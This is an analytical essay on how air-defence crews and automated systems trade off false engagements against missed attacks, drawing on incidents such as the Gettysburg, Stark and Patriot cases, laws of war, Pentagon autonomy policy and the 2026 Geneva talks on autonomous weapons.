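Small choices about counting can change an interception rate a lot. Al Arabiya's *Iran’s drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026) gives official figures from the first days of the war. The United Arab Emirates detected 189 ballistic missiles and intercepted 175. Thirteen fell into the sea and one landed on its territory. The interception rate is 93% if the total includes the missiles that fell into the sea and 99% if it doesn't. The right choice depends on whether the defenders let those thirteen go because they posed no danger, or tried to hit them and failed. Qatar intercepted 97% of ballistic missiles but only 62% of drones (24 out of 39), so a single national rate would not show that its defence against drones was weaker.

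Governments also report different figures. CSIS found that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only the number of interceptions, which is not enough to calculate an interception rate. The Emirates stopped publishing interceptions after 9 March. It was unclear whether each country's total included missiles that American forces had shot down, so adding national and American figures together could count some interceptions twice. The United States had not independently verified the Gulf states' rates.

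Missiles can also fail on their own. U.S. Central Command's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026) describes an attack in June in which interceptors stopped three missiles aimed at Bahrain, while two aimed at Kuwait fell short or broke up. Air defence therefore accounts for only three of the five missiles that failed to hit their targets.

Even when a crew fires, it can be hard to tell whether the interceptor worked. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army later reduced this to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, while congressional auditors put the figure at 9% and the Israeli military at 2%. The auditors' 9% was the share of engagements with strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead, so it doesn't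 show that the rest failed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the dispute eight years after the war. Given how long experts disagreed, we should be cautious about wartime totals released within days.

### How an attacker gets through

The most useful number for understanding the decision to fire would be how often a crew saw an attacker, judged it harmless and held fire. Published counts of missed attacks combine that mistake with several others.

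| Why the attacker got through | Example | Would better judgement by the operator have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors didn't detect it | The drone that hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, March 2026 | No |
| The crew detected it but thought it harmless | The Iraqi jet that attacked the *Stark* | Yes |
| The defenders chose to save interceptors | Some Iranian missiles and drones in July 2026, according to one official | Only if they chose the wrong targets |
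| The crew fired and missed | Many of the Scuds in 1991, if the sceptics are right | Perhaps, if they fired too late |

In December, nine months after the Port Shuaiba attack, ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) reported the main finding of the Army's investigation. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) adds that radar didn't detect the drone, no alarm sounded and the Army blamed nobody. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation. If the Army is right, nobody at the port made a wrong decision about the drone, because there was no radar contact to make a decision about.

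Shortages of interceptors make the count even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that by 30 March Gulf countries had used at least 2,400 interceptors against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones, though it notes that the official reports behind the launch figures aren't comprehensive. TWZ cites estimates that the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell from about 2,300 before the war to 1,030 at the ceasefire in April. In July an unnamed official told The Intercept (2026) that stocks were so low that American forces were no longer shooting down every missile and drone. The claim is plausible but rests on that one source. A crew following such a policy would let an attacker through on purpose, which would look the same in the statistics as failing to recognise it.

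### The decisions nobody counts

False engagements are probably easier to count than missed identifications, because a destroyed friendly jet is hard to hide. But a list of aircraft lost leaves out false engagements that did no damage, such as the *Hessen*'s shots at the American drone, and it leaves out more of them when the weapon is less reliable. If interceptors hit friendly aircraft 70% of the time, ten shootdowns imply about 14 false engagements.

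Near misses in which nobody fires are rarer still in public records. Hawley mentions several "close calls" with friendly aircraft during the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third Patriot incident in 2003, in which a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter attacked its radar in response. If the pilot had flown home instead, few people outside the battery might have heard of it. A crew that nearly shoots down a friendly aircraft has little reason to tell anyone, particularly if an inquiry could end a career.

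Some of what forces do record is secret. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot study, but the complete report is classified. US Central Command refused to give TWZ the number of interceptions by the Navy and Air Force in 2026. Forces have good reasons for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew which contacts a system tends to misjudge could imitate them. But as a result, outsiders learn about a system's successes, which its owners like to announce, more easily than about its mistakes.

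The biggest gap in the record is the number of times a crew correctly held fire. Suppose Patriot wrongly labelled 20 friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003, and crews rejected 18 of those labels. The human check would have stopped 90% of the machine's false alarms. Suppose instead that the machine made only two such mistakes and crews accepted both. It would have made a tenth as many errors, but the human check would have stopped none of them. Both cases end with two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties. A force deciding whether to retrain its operators or rewrite its software needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and it can find out only by recording the shots that crews refused to take.

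## What law and policy require of the person who decides

Before an operator sees a doubtful contact, diplomats have already limited his choice of threshold through treaties, commanders through rules of engagement, and defence ministries through decisions about what a weapon may do by itself. Any rule for cases of doubt works like a threshold because it settles which of the two errors the operator should risk, even though none of these rules gives a probability.

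### Doubt and the duty to check

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, governs attacks in wars between states. Its definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so a battery protecting a city must follow the Protocol's rules on attacks. Under Article 50, anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, which would include an airliner.

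States read the presumption as allowing an attack despite some doubt. If any doubt were enough to trigger it, it would forbid almost every shot at an aircraft beyond visual range, because an operator looking at a symbol is rarely certain. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption covers only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that any such presumption existed. The department then adopted a version of it.

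If doubt means holding fire, the threshold for firing has to be above 50%, so the presumption implies that a false engagement is worse than a missed attack, but not how much worse. A commander who requires 60% certainty and one who requires 95% could both claim to follow it, although the first treats a false engagement as 1.5 times as bad as a missed attack and the second as 19 times.

Article 57 adds a duty of precaution. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with more time must do more to check. A crew with 90 seconds before a sea-skimming missile arrives may manage two radio calls, while a crew watching an aircraft 13 minutes away has little excuse for not consulting the civil control centre.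 The duty to cancel continues after launch, so a crew that recognises an airliner while its missile is in flight must cut the guidance if it still can.

The same duty limits the orders a commander can give. "Weapons free", which allows fire at unidentified contacts, is hard to reconcile with verification when airliners are flying nearby, but much easier to defend in closed airspace. Article 58 of the Protocol, which Iran has signed but not ratified, obliges states to protect their own civilians from the dangers of military operations as far as they can, and closing the airspace is an obvious way to do it.

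The rules on civilians do not protect friendly forces. A crew that shoots down an allied jet by mistake has not broken them, so preventing fratricide depends almost entirely on rules of engagement, equipment and training.

### Weapons against civil aircraft

In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The following year, states added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people aboard when intercepting one. A state may order an intruding airliner to land, but the article makes no exception for an aircraft that is off course or silent.

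It does preserve states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, which leaves room to argue that a state may shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a city. Firing would count as a "hit" in signal detection terms because the threat is real, but it would also kill everyone aboard, including the innocent passengers. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not do this because it would be using the passengers as mere objects to save others, reasoning that applies however high the estimate of P.

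It is less clear whether an honest mistake breaches Article 3 bis. In May 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia denies responsibility, so the ruling is a poor guide to how the council would treat a state that admits firing by mistake, as Iran does over Flight 752. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case against Iran over that flight before the same council in 2024.

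### Firing before certainty

Self-defence rules start from the opposite concern, that forces will fail to fire at a real threat. In the American standing rules of engagement, a *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they protect. *Hostile intent* is the threat of an imminent use of force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and people at any level of command may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they know at the time. If time allows, they should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

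An unidentified aircraft flying towards a ship can therefore fall under two rules with different defaults. Under the presumption of civilian status, the captain must hold fire while he has serious doubt about what the aircraft is. The self-defence rule allows him to fire, despite some doubt, if he reasonably believes that it is about to attack. He can follow both rules only if he bases that belief on behaviour that distinguishes attackers from airliners. Switching on a missile seeker does distinguish them, but flying towards the ship and failing to answer the radio may not, as the *Vincennes* incident showed.

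The law also treats the two errors differently afterwards. Attacking civilians is a grave breach of the Protocol only if the attacker does it wilfully, so an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a bomber will seldom be a war criminal. An operator who fails to stop a missile hasn't broken the laws of war, though the military may end his career. Treaties therefore give operators a further reason to avoid firing on civilians, while much of the pressure to avoid missing an attack comes from military discipline.

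Administrative rules can also affect how officials weigh the two kinds of error. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memorandum doesn't change the procedures for using these weapons. It speeds up approval of the weapons, not the decision to fire them. Still, an official who must justify every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful requests.

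### The American directive on autonomy

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, though people sometimes read it that way. When the current version came out in 2023, a Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had kept the phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version and missed an opportunity to clarify it.

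The directive mainly addresses false engagements. As quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, it defines an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. This definition does not include a system that fails to respond to an incoming missile. The directive covers that failure only through its general requirement that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

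Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. An air defence system is exempt if an operator supervises it, it engages only "materiel targets", and it defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. The weapon can be away from what it defends if it is on the same network. On a plain reading, the exemption covers the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot.

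The exemption makes sense for a mass missile attack. But it depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, not on the air traffic where the weapon is eventually used. Patriot's automatic mode was meant for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 it operated among thousands of friendly flights. It is also unclear how far the word "materiel" protects crewed aircraft, which are equipment but carry people. Exempt systems must still pass ordinary testing, and officials must record why each system qualifies.

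They must also meet the directive's rules on displays. The operator must be able to tell his own actions from the system's, and the display must give clear feedback on the system's status. The sailors on the *Gettysburg* who didn't know that their IFF was failing lacked that feedback. These rules may help an operator's judgement more than the directive's well-known phrase about human judgment, because he can't decide well without knowing what his equipment is doing.

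In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the department may have finished an update without announcing it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles, because the software increasingly selects the targets. In air defence, this would include the networks that combine radar tracks and assign interceptors. But the proposed definition applies only to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program that labels an airliner "hostile" but needs an operator's approval to fire would still fall outside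 it, even though automation bias causes harm in these cases, when an operator trusts a wrong label.

Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum also places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators, and requires agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use. The memorandum followed a dispute earlier in the year in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

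The Pentagon can hold itself accountable only if it has people to do the checking. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April.

### The talks in Geneva

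Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. That wording left open whether the agreement would be binding.

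The chair's 2025 draft called for measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The aim is sensible, but a crew that learns only to distrust the machine may start rejecting correct warnings. Researchers also don't yet know how often an operator should overrule a given system, so compliance would be hard to check, and a state could satisfy the rule by adding a lecture to a training course.

Early in 2026 delegates were still arguing over the text. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that some wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to ban systems that don't allow meaningful human control. But the number of states that supported moving from the draft to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The chair of the talks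 told a United Nations meeting that delegates had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

The decision then passed to the convention's Review Conference, which met from 16 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

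The parties agreed to two more years of work. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts will now develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

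Opponents of a new treaty can point out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) confirms. They can also argue that a treaty would mostly restrain the states that obey it. Supporters reply that the existing rules don't specify how much control a person must have. General rules can leave much open to interpretation, as the presumption of civilian status does.

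The main proposals would not ban most air defences. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. A gun that fires at missiles would fall under the restrictions. In 2021 the Red Cross suggested limiting such weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, and requiring human supervision. The first limit would change the base rate by keeping harmless contacts away from the weapon. This limit would suit a warship in open water much better than a battery beside Tehran's airport.

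Ukraine, which faces far more drones and missiles than most states, was among those that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This suggests its government doesn't expect such a treaty to cripple its air defence, though it may also be counting on exemptions.

### Does human authorisation make defence safer?

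A rule that a person must approve every shot the machine proposes can prevent false engagements, but it can't stop an attacker the machine has overlooked, because it can only remove shots. If the operator sometimes answers too late, as in the earlier example, the rule also lets through attackers the machine has detected, so it makes airliner passengers safer but puts people under attack at greater risk.

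Requiring human approval before firing weakens defence most for weapons like Phalanx, which have only seconds to fire. It may not weaken defence at all when an unidentified aircraft is still several minutes away.

The gain from requiring human approval depends on whether the approver has independent information, because without it he has little reason to refuse. If a treaty required a human decision but did not also require time and independent information, operators could end up approving many requests to fire with very little judgement.

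Supporters of human authorisation argue that, whatever the error rates, somebody should be accountable when a weapon kills the wrong people, and nobody can put a computer on trial. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible, but that person need not approve each shot. The commander who switches on automatic mode over busy airspace has more influence on what happens than a sailor with four seconds to press a button, and it would be unfair to blame the sailor just because his name is on the record.

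The case for having a person approve each shot is stronger when the legal judgement depends on details the commander couldn't have known beforehand. He can decide in advance that anything flying towards his ship at twice the speed of sound is a missile, but not whether a particular slow aircraft is a lost airliner. Some people also think it is wrong for a machine to kill a person unless another person has considered it. This objection has little force when the target is an empty drone and more when it is a crewed aircraft, but anyone who accepts it still has to explain why it outweighs the lives of a ship's crew when nobody answers the request for approval in time.

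The other reply concerns rare cases that no test foresaw. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, a consideration that the designers had not programmed into the system.

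Petrov's case is evidence that a person can catch an error that the machine's designers missed, but it doesn't show how often people do. He also relied on knowledge that didn't come from the satellites. An unforeseen case can also be a real attack. Like Petrov, the officers of the *Stark* had a sensible reason to think that nothing was wrong.

The argument from rare cases also supports the power to stop a shot more clearly than a duty to approve one. An operator who has time to notice something odd can prevent the shot under either arrangement. The two differ only when he doesn't answer, because only a system that needs his approval then holds fire. Holding fire is the better default on a quiet night like Petrov's, but perhaps not during a mass attack.

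## Design choices and which error each one reduces

A force that wants fewer mistakes can give its crews better evidence, change how much evidence they need before firing, or limit the harm when they are wrong. The table sorts the main measures by their effect when they work and crews use them well.

| Measure | What it changes | False engagements | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors, working IFF and data links | Sensitivity (d′) | Fewer | Fewer |
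| Earlier detection | Time for another look | Fewer | Fewer |
| Closed airspace and safe corridors | Mix of traffic | Fewer | Fewer |
| Higher machine threshold | Threshold | Fewer | More |
| Holding fire when nobody answers | Threshold, in effect | Fewer | More |
| "Weapons tight" instead of "weapons free" | Threshold | Fewer | More |
| Automatic block on firing at protected aircraft | Threshold for some contacts | Fewer | More |
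| Warnings and jamming before firing | Cost of acting on weak evidence | Fewer | Fewer |
| Missiles that the crew can abort | Cost of a false engagement | As many, but less deadly | Little change |
| A second layer of defence | Cost of holding fire at first | Fewer, if crews wait | Fewer |

### Better evidence and more time

A second source of identification helps most if it can be right when the first is wrong. Shared air pictures make it hard to tell whether sources are independent. If one ship labels a jet as a missile, the label may appear on three other ships' screens, and a captain who sees four ships agree may be seeing one ship's label repeated.

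*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes TIDY, a method for combining reports from a war zone. TIDY groups sources that are likely to report the same thing, such as members of one organisation, and gives less weight to reports from sources that have been less reliable. An air defence network could likewise count all copies of a label as one report, and show which ship made the identification and with what sensor. Classifiers can also share mistakes. Feldman and colleagues point out that there is often only one "best" model for a set of data, and recommend developing several different models so that an enemy who learns to fool one can't rely on fooling the rest.

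A ship can gain time by using a radar that is higher up. For a sea-skimming missile, the horizon is about 28 kilometres from a ship's mast but about 365 kilometres from a radar aircraft at 7,500 metres. If an aircraft above the ship picks up a missile travelling at 300 metres a second when it is 150 kilometres away, the ship has more than eight minutes instead of 90 seconds, which is enough time to send a fighter to look. But the ship then depends on that aircraft, and the radar on the aircraft above the *Gettysburg* was faulty.

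Repairing IFF may do as much good as buying a new sensor. After the *Gettysburg* shot down the F/A-18F, the US Navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ. The Navy clearly took the faults seriously, but the amount it spent doesn't measure how often the system now fails to show a friendly reply.

### What the screen should show

In the earlier example of 100,000 contacts, an ideal operator made 533 errors with a yes-or-no label from the machine and 424 with its exact score. A label with three levels, such as "hostile", "doubtful" and "harmless", would cut errors to about 470 if designers set the boundaries well, which is more than half of the reduction achieved with the exact score.

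An operator who adjusted perfectly to each level could achieve this. But the student pilots who received a "maybe" alert did no better overall than those who didn't, so a force should test a graded label on its own crews before adopting it.

A probability would be easier to use than a score, but the machine needs a base rate to calculate one. McCarley and colleagues could give their decision aid the correct base rate because they had set it themselves. On a ship, somebody would have to supply it, and the display should show which figure the machine is using. Feldman and colleagues also want a system to indicate when its confidence is low, which would be most useful for contacts unlike any its designers tested it on.

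The display could also list the evidence against whatever identity the crew favours. For a contact labelled "fighter", it might show a steady climb and a civil transponder code. For one labelled "airliner", it might show a turn out of the air lane or a radar that has just switched on. This is worth trying because the large screens on the *Vincennes* didn't show the altitude that contradicted what the crew believed. The display should combine cues with a common cause, so that an airliner's silence on three military channels appears as one item, not three.

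Such a list can fail in at least two ways. Nearly every contact has something odd about it, so the list may grow long and crews may learn to ignore it. Designers would do better to show only the two or three strongest items. An enemy aircraft imitating an airliner would also add false evidence to the list, which might persuade a crew that had correctly identified it as hostile to change its mind.

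The same screen should also show sensor faults. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the *Gettysburg* crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working as "expectation and false belief". A system could check for such faults by challenging aircraft already known to be friendly. Suppose a healthy system fails to show 5% of their replies. The chance that it would miss five or more out of ten is about 1 in 16,000, so after that many misses the display should warn the crew that a missing reply means little.

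An intermittent fault might escape this check. The warning stops the crew from treating silence as strong evidence, but it doesn't make a jet easier to identify. The crew will therefore hold fire more often, sometimes when the target is a real missile, until somebody repairs the equipment.

### A crew member who argues the other side

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the *Gettysburg*'s chain of command for failing to spot warning signs or voice concerns, and for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. The Navy expects everyone to provide "forceful backup", but a busy sailor can easily assume somebody else will speak up.

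A captain could instead give one person the job of challenging the current identification. That person would need a separate source of information, no other task during the engagement, and the authority to demand an answer before the captain fires, if there is time. Some distance from the work may help. In the *Gettysburg* case, according to Air Force Times, the strike group's first indication of serious trouble came when its military lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that the crew had identified as a missile. The lawyer presumably had no weapon to prepare. This is only one case, however, and the lawyer saw the symbols too late.

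A challenger will also prevent some correct shots. With the in-the-loop system described earlier, a crew facing 10,000 contacts fires on about 50 attackers and 35 harmless contacts when 1% are hostile, and on 2,520 attackers and 18 harmless contacts when half are hostile. If a challenger stops half of the false engagements and one in 20 of the correct shots, he prevents about 17 false engagements and causes 2.5 missed attacks when 1% of contacts are hostile. When half are hostile, he prevents about nine false engagements and causes 126 missed attacks. In that case he does more harm than good unless a false engagement is at least 14 times as bad as a missed attack.

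His job should therefore change with the traffic, and it should include challenging decisions to hold fire. On the *Stark*, someone needed to ask why nobody had sent a radio warning. He will be little use on any ship if he hears only the reports that misled everyone else, or if his challenge becomes a formality before each shot.

### Changing the threshold on purpose

The machine's threshold, its default when nobody answers and the weapons control status all affect how much evidence is enough to fire. No setting suits all traffic, so somebody has to change it. That should usually be a commander, who may know about a planned strike, a ceasefire or a returning patrol that no sensor can detect.

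Aegis crews already prepare some of these changes in advance. According to Feldman and colleagues, a ship's doctrine review board, made up of officers and senior enlisted sailors, prepares "packages" of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour for the coming mission before each deployment. The captain can then activate them as needed. A ship might have one package for a missile raid, another for patrols near air lanes and a third for recovering aircraft. The board has more time to weigh the consequences of each error than a captain under attack. But the method fails if the captain activates the wrong package, forgets to change it or gives an order that the crew misunderstands, as happened with Patriot's "ready" order in 2003.

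A machine that estimates the base rate and adjusts its own threshold can keep increasing its false alarms. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless contacts, and no attackers are present. If it counts its alerts as attackers, it will estimate that 5% of contacts are hostile and lower its threshold. It will then flag more harmless contacts, and its estimate will rise again. A machine could safely notify operators of a possible change in traffic, but it should base the notice on confirmed identifications.

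### Making mistakes less costly

Warnings and jamming let a crew act on weak evidence without killing anyone. A warning is more useful if it gives the contact's transponder code, position and speed, so the pilot knows it is meant for him. Jamming may turn away a drone that depends on satellite navigation, but it does little against one that navigates without outside signals. It can also make nearby airliners stray from their routes.

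If a crew can abort half of its false engagements in time, a false engagement does half as much harm on average. If the two kinds of error were otherwise equally serious, the probability that an aircraft is hostile needed to justify firing then falls from 50% to 33%. A crew that adopts the lower threshold will fire at more harmless aircraft than before and depend on noticing its mistakes within seconds.

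An abort switch is of little value unless everyone knows who may order its use and the person at the switch can hear the order, as the *Gettysburg* case shows. Air Force Times reports that after a voice call of "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use it.

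A second layer of defence reduces the pressure to fire early. Suppose a long-range missile stops 70% of attackers and a gun closer to the ship stops 80% of those that get through, so that together they stop 94%. If the crew doesn't fire the missile, and knows whether the contact is hostile by the time it comes within range of the gun, the gun alone stops 80% of attackers. The early shot adds only 14 percentage points, so if the two errors are equally serious, the crew should be 88% sure the contact is hostile before firing the missile. Without the gun, 59% would be enough.

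This reasoning is dangerous if the second layer isn't ready, as the *Stark*'s gun wasn't, or if a large raid would overwhelm it. The crew also may not know much more about the contact by the time it comes within range of the gun.

### A machine that can block fire but not start it

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a one-sided design called MinAI (minimally-just AI). People choose the target as they do now. The weapon carries a classifier that looks for protected objects, such as a vehicle marked with a red cross, and for signs of surrender. If the classifier finds one that the targeting team didn't expect, it calls off the attack, but it can't choose a target or begin an attack.

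Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "MaxAI", which would also have to judge which attacks are permissible or even obligatory. This requires reasoning about questions such as whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. Recognising a short list of forbidden targets is a much easier engineering problem.

The proposal covers attacks in general, and most of its examples are strikes on ground targets. Devitt and colleagues list every combination of right and wrong judgements for a weapon with this safeguard.

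| What the object is | Operator's judgement | Machine's judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Correct protection |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Correct protection, because the operator holds fire |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Correct protection, because the machine blocks the attack |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Failure to protect |
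| Not protected | Protected | Protected | False protection |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | False protection, because the operator holds fire |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | False protection, because the machine blocks the attack |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Lawful attack goes ahead |

The machine changes the result only when it blocks a shot the operator wants to take. A correct block saves a hospital or an airliner, but a mistaken one protects an attacker. Devitt and colleagues call the design a safety net that doesn't detract from anything a human would do, but they accept that it will sometimes call off a lawful strike. A pilot whose strike on a depot is called off may be able to try again the next day, whereas a blocked air defence shot may leave a missile on its way to the ship.

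The best argument for MinAI is that people often make the mistakes it is meant to catch. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of over 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which found that most resulted from human error. Attackers overlooked signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. The analysis doesn't show how many of these errors a classifier would have caught. Devitt and colleagues also note that an infrared sensor may not pick up a coloured cross, and radar can't detect paint. An air defence version would need other cues, such as a civil code that matches a flight plan and a take-off tracked by radar.

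Suppose an operator fires on 80% of attackers and 2% of airliners. The machine correctly classifies 90% of airliners as protected and misclassifies 3% of attackers as airliners, and its errors are independent of the operator's. The table gives the results for 10,000 contacts. In the last row, the enemy imitates airliners so well that the machine misclassifies half of the attackers.

| | 1% hostile: false engagements | 1% hostile: missed attacks | 50% hostile: false engagements | 50% hostile: missed attacks |
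|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 198 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| With the block | 20 | 22 | 10 | 1,120 |
| With the block, when the enemy imitates airliners | 20 | 60 | 10 | 3,000 |

The block is clearly worthwhile when attackers are rare and don't imitate airliners, because it prevents about 178 false engagements and lets through only two or three more attackers. But when half of the contacts are hostile and the enemy imitates airliners, it prevents 90 false engagements and lets through 2,000 more attackers.

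Galliott and Scholz anticipate the objection about imitation and reply that using a protected symbol in this way is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid, and that forces could check suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. They add that the weapon should respond only to protected objects that the targeting team didn't expect, so planners who had already exposed a fake could still attack it. That would work for a building that a force has watched for days, but not for a contact 90 seconds away.

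Devitt and colleagues give the example of a tank with a red cross painted on it. A good classifier would recognise the tank's outline, and other sources would show that no aid organisation had reported a vehicle there. The equivalent in air defence is a contact that sends an airliner's code but flies at 900 metres a second or never took off from an airport. Such checks will expose a crude imitation, but a cruise missile that follows an air lane at 250 metres a second would pass more of them.

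An enemy may also attack the classifier itself. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Another team repeated the test with a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole picture, and the detector recognised every sign. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team but say more research is needed. They want designers to publish MinAI code and data so others can find and fix weaknesses. Feldman and colleagues warn that an enemy can study public models for ways to fool them. A force could reduce that risk by publishing the test images but keeping its own trained model secret.

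A sensible version for air defence would limit the block to contacts that behave like aircraft in every respect the crew can measure, and would let a second officer override it. The override would weaken the protection for airliners, because both officers might believe the same false report. But without it, an enemy imitating a protected aircraft could attack a crew that had recognised him but was unable to fire.

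### When the ship's own aircraft return

During an hour-long attack, the crew of a cruiser guarding an aircraft carrier might see eight missiles and two friendly jets approach. In the next hour, twelve jets return to land on the carrier and one late missile arrives. The share of contacts that are hostile has fallen from 80% to about 8%. If missing a missile is still five times as bad as firing on a friendly jet, the crew should now require evidence 48 times as strong as before.

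For the second hour, the table compares a crew that keeps the best threshold for the attack with one that changes to the best threshold for the return.

| | Threshold unchanged | Threshold raised |
|---|---|---|
| IFF and data link faulty (d′ = 2) | Fires on 8.3 of the 12 jets, with a 0.6% chance of missing the missile | Fires on 0.9 jets, with a 29% chance of missing the missile |
| IFF and data link working (d′ = 4) | Fires on 1.3 jets, with a 0.3% chance of missing the missile | Fires on 0.2 jets, with a 4% chance of missing the missile |

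With faulty equipment, raising the threshold saves about seven jets but makes the crew much more likely to miss the missile. Working equipment saves about as many jets without that drawback. The crew needs both working equipment and the right threshold, because with faulty equipment it would fire on about one jet in thirteen even at the right threshold.

The commander of the group's air defence should order the change, since he is responsible for every ship that might fire. He should act on a signal from the carrier, whose crew knows how many aircraft are still in the air, and the signal should arrive before the first of them reaches an agreed distance. The destruction of the last known missile is a poor signal because the enemy may launch more. The commander could order "weapons tight" in the return corridor only, and leave the crew free to fire at anything outside it or at any contact moving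 at a missile's speed.

Every operations room should also display the number of friendly aircraft that have yet to land. If three are still airborne and the screen shows no friendly aircraft, the crew knows that its identification has failed. The *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked this check. Air Force Times reports that the two jets appeared as "unknown" and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

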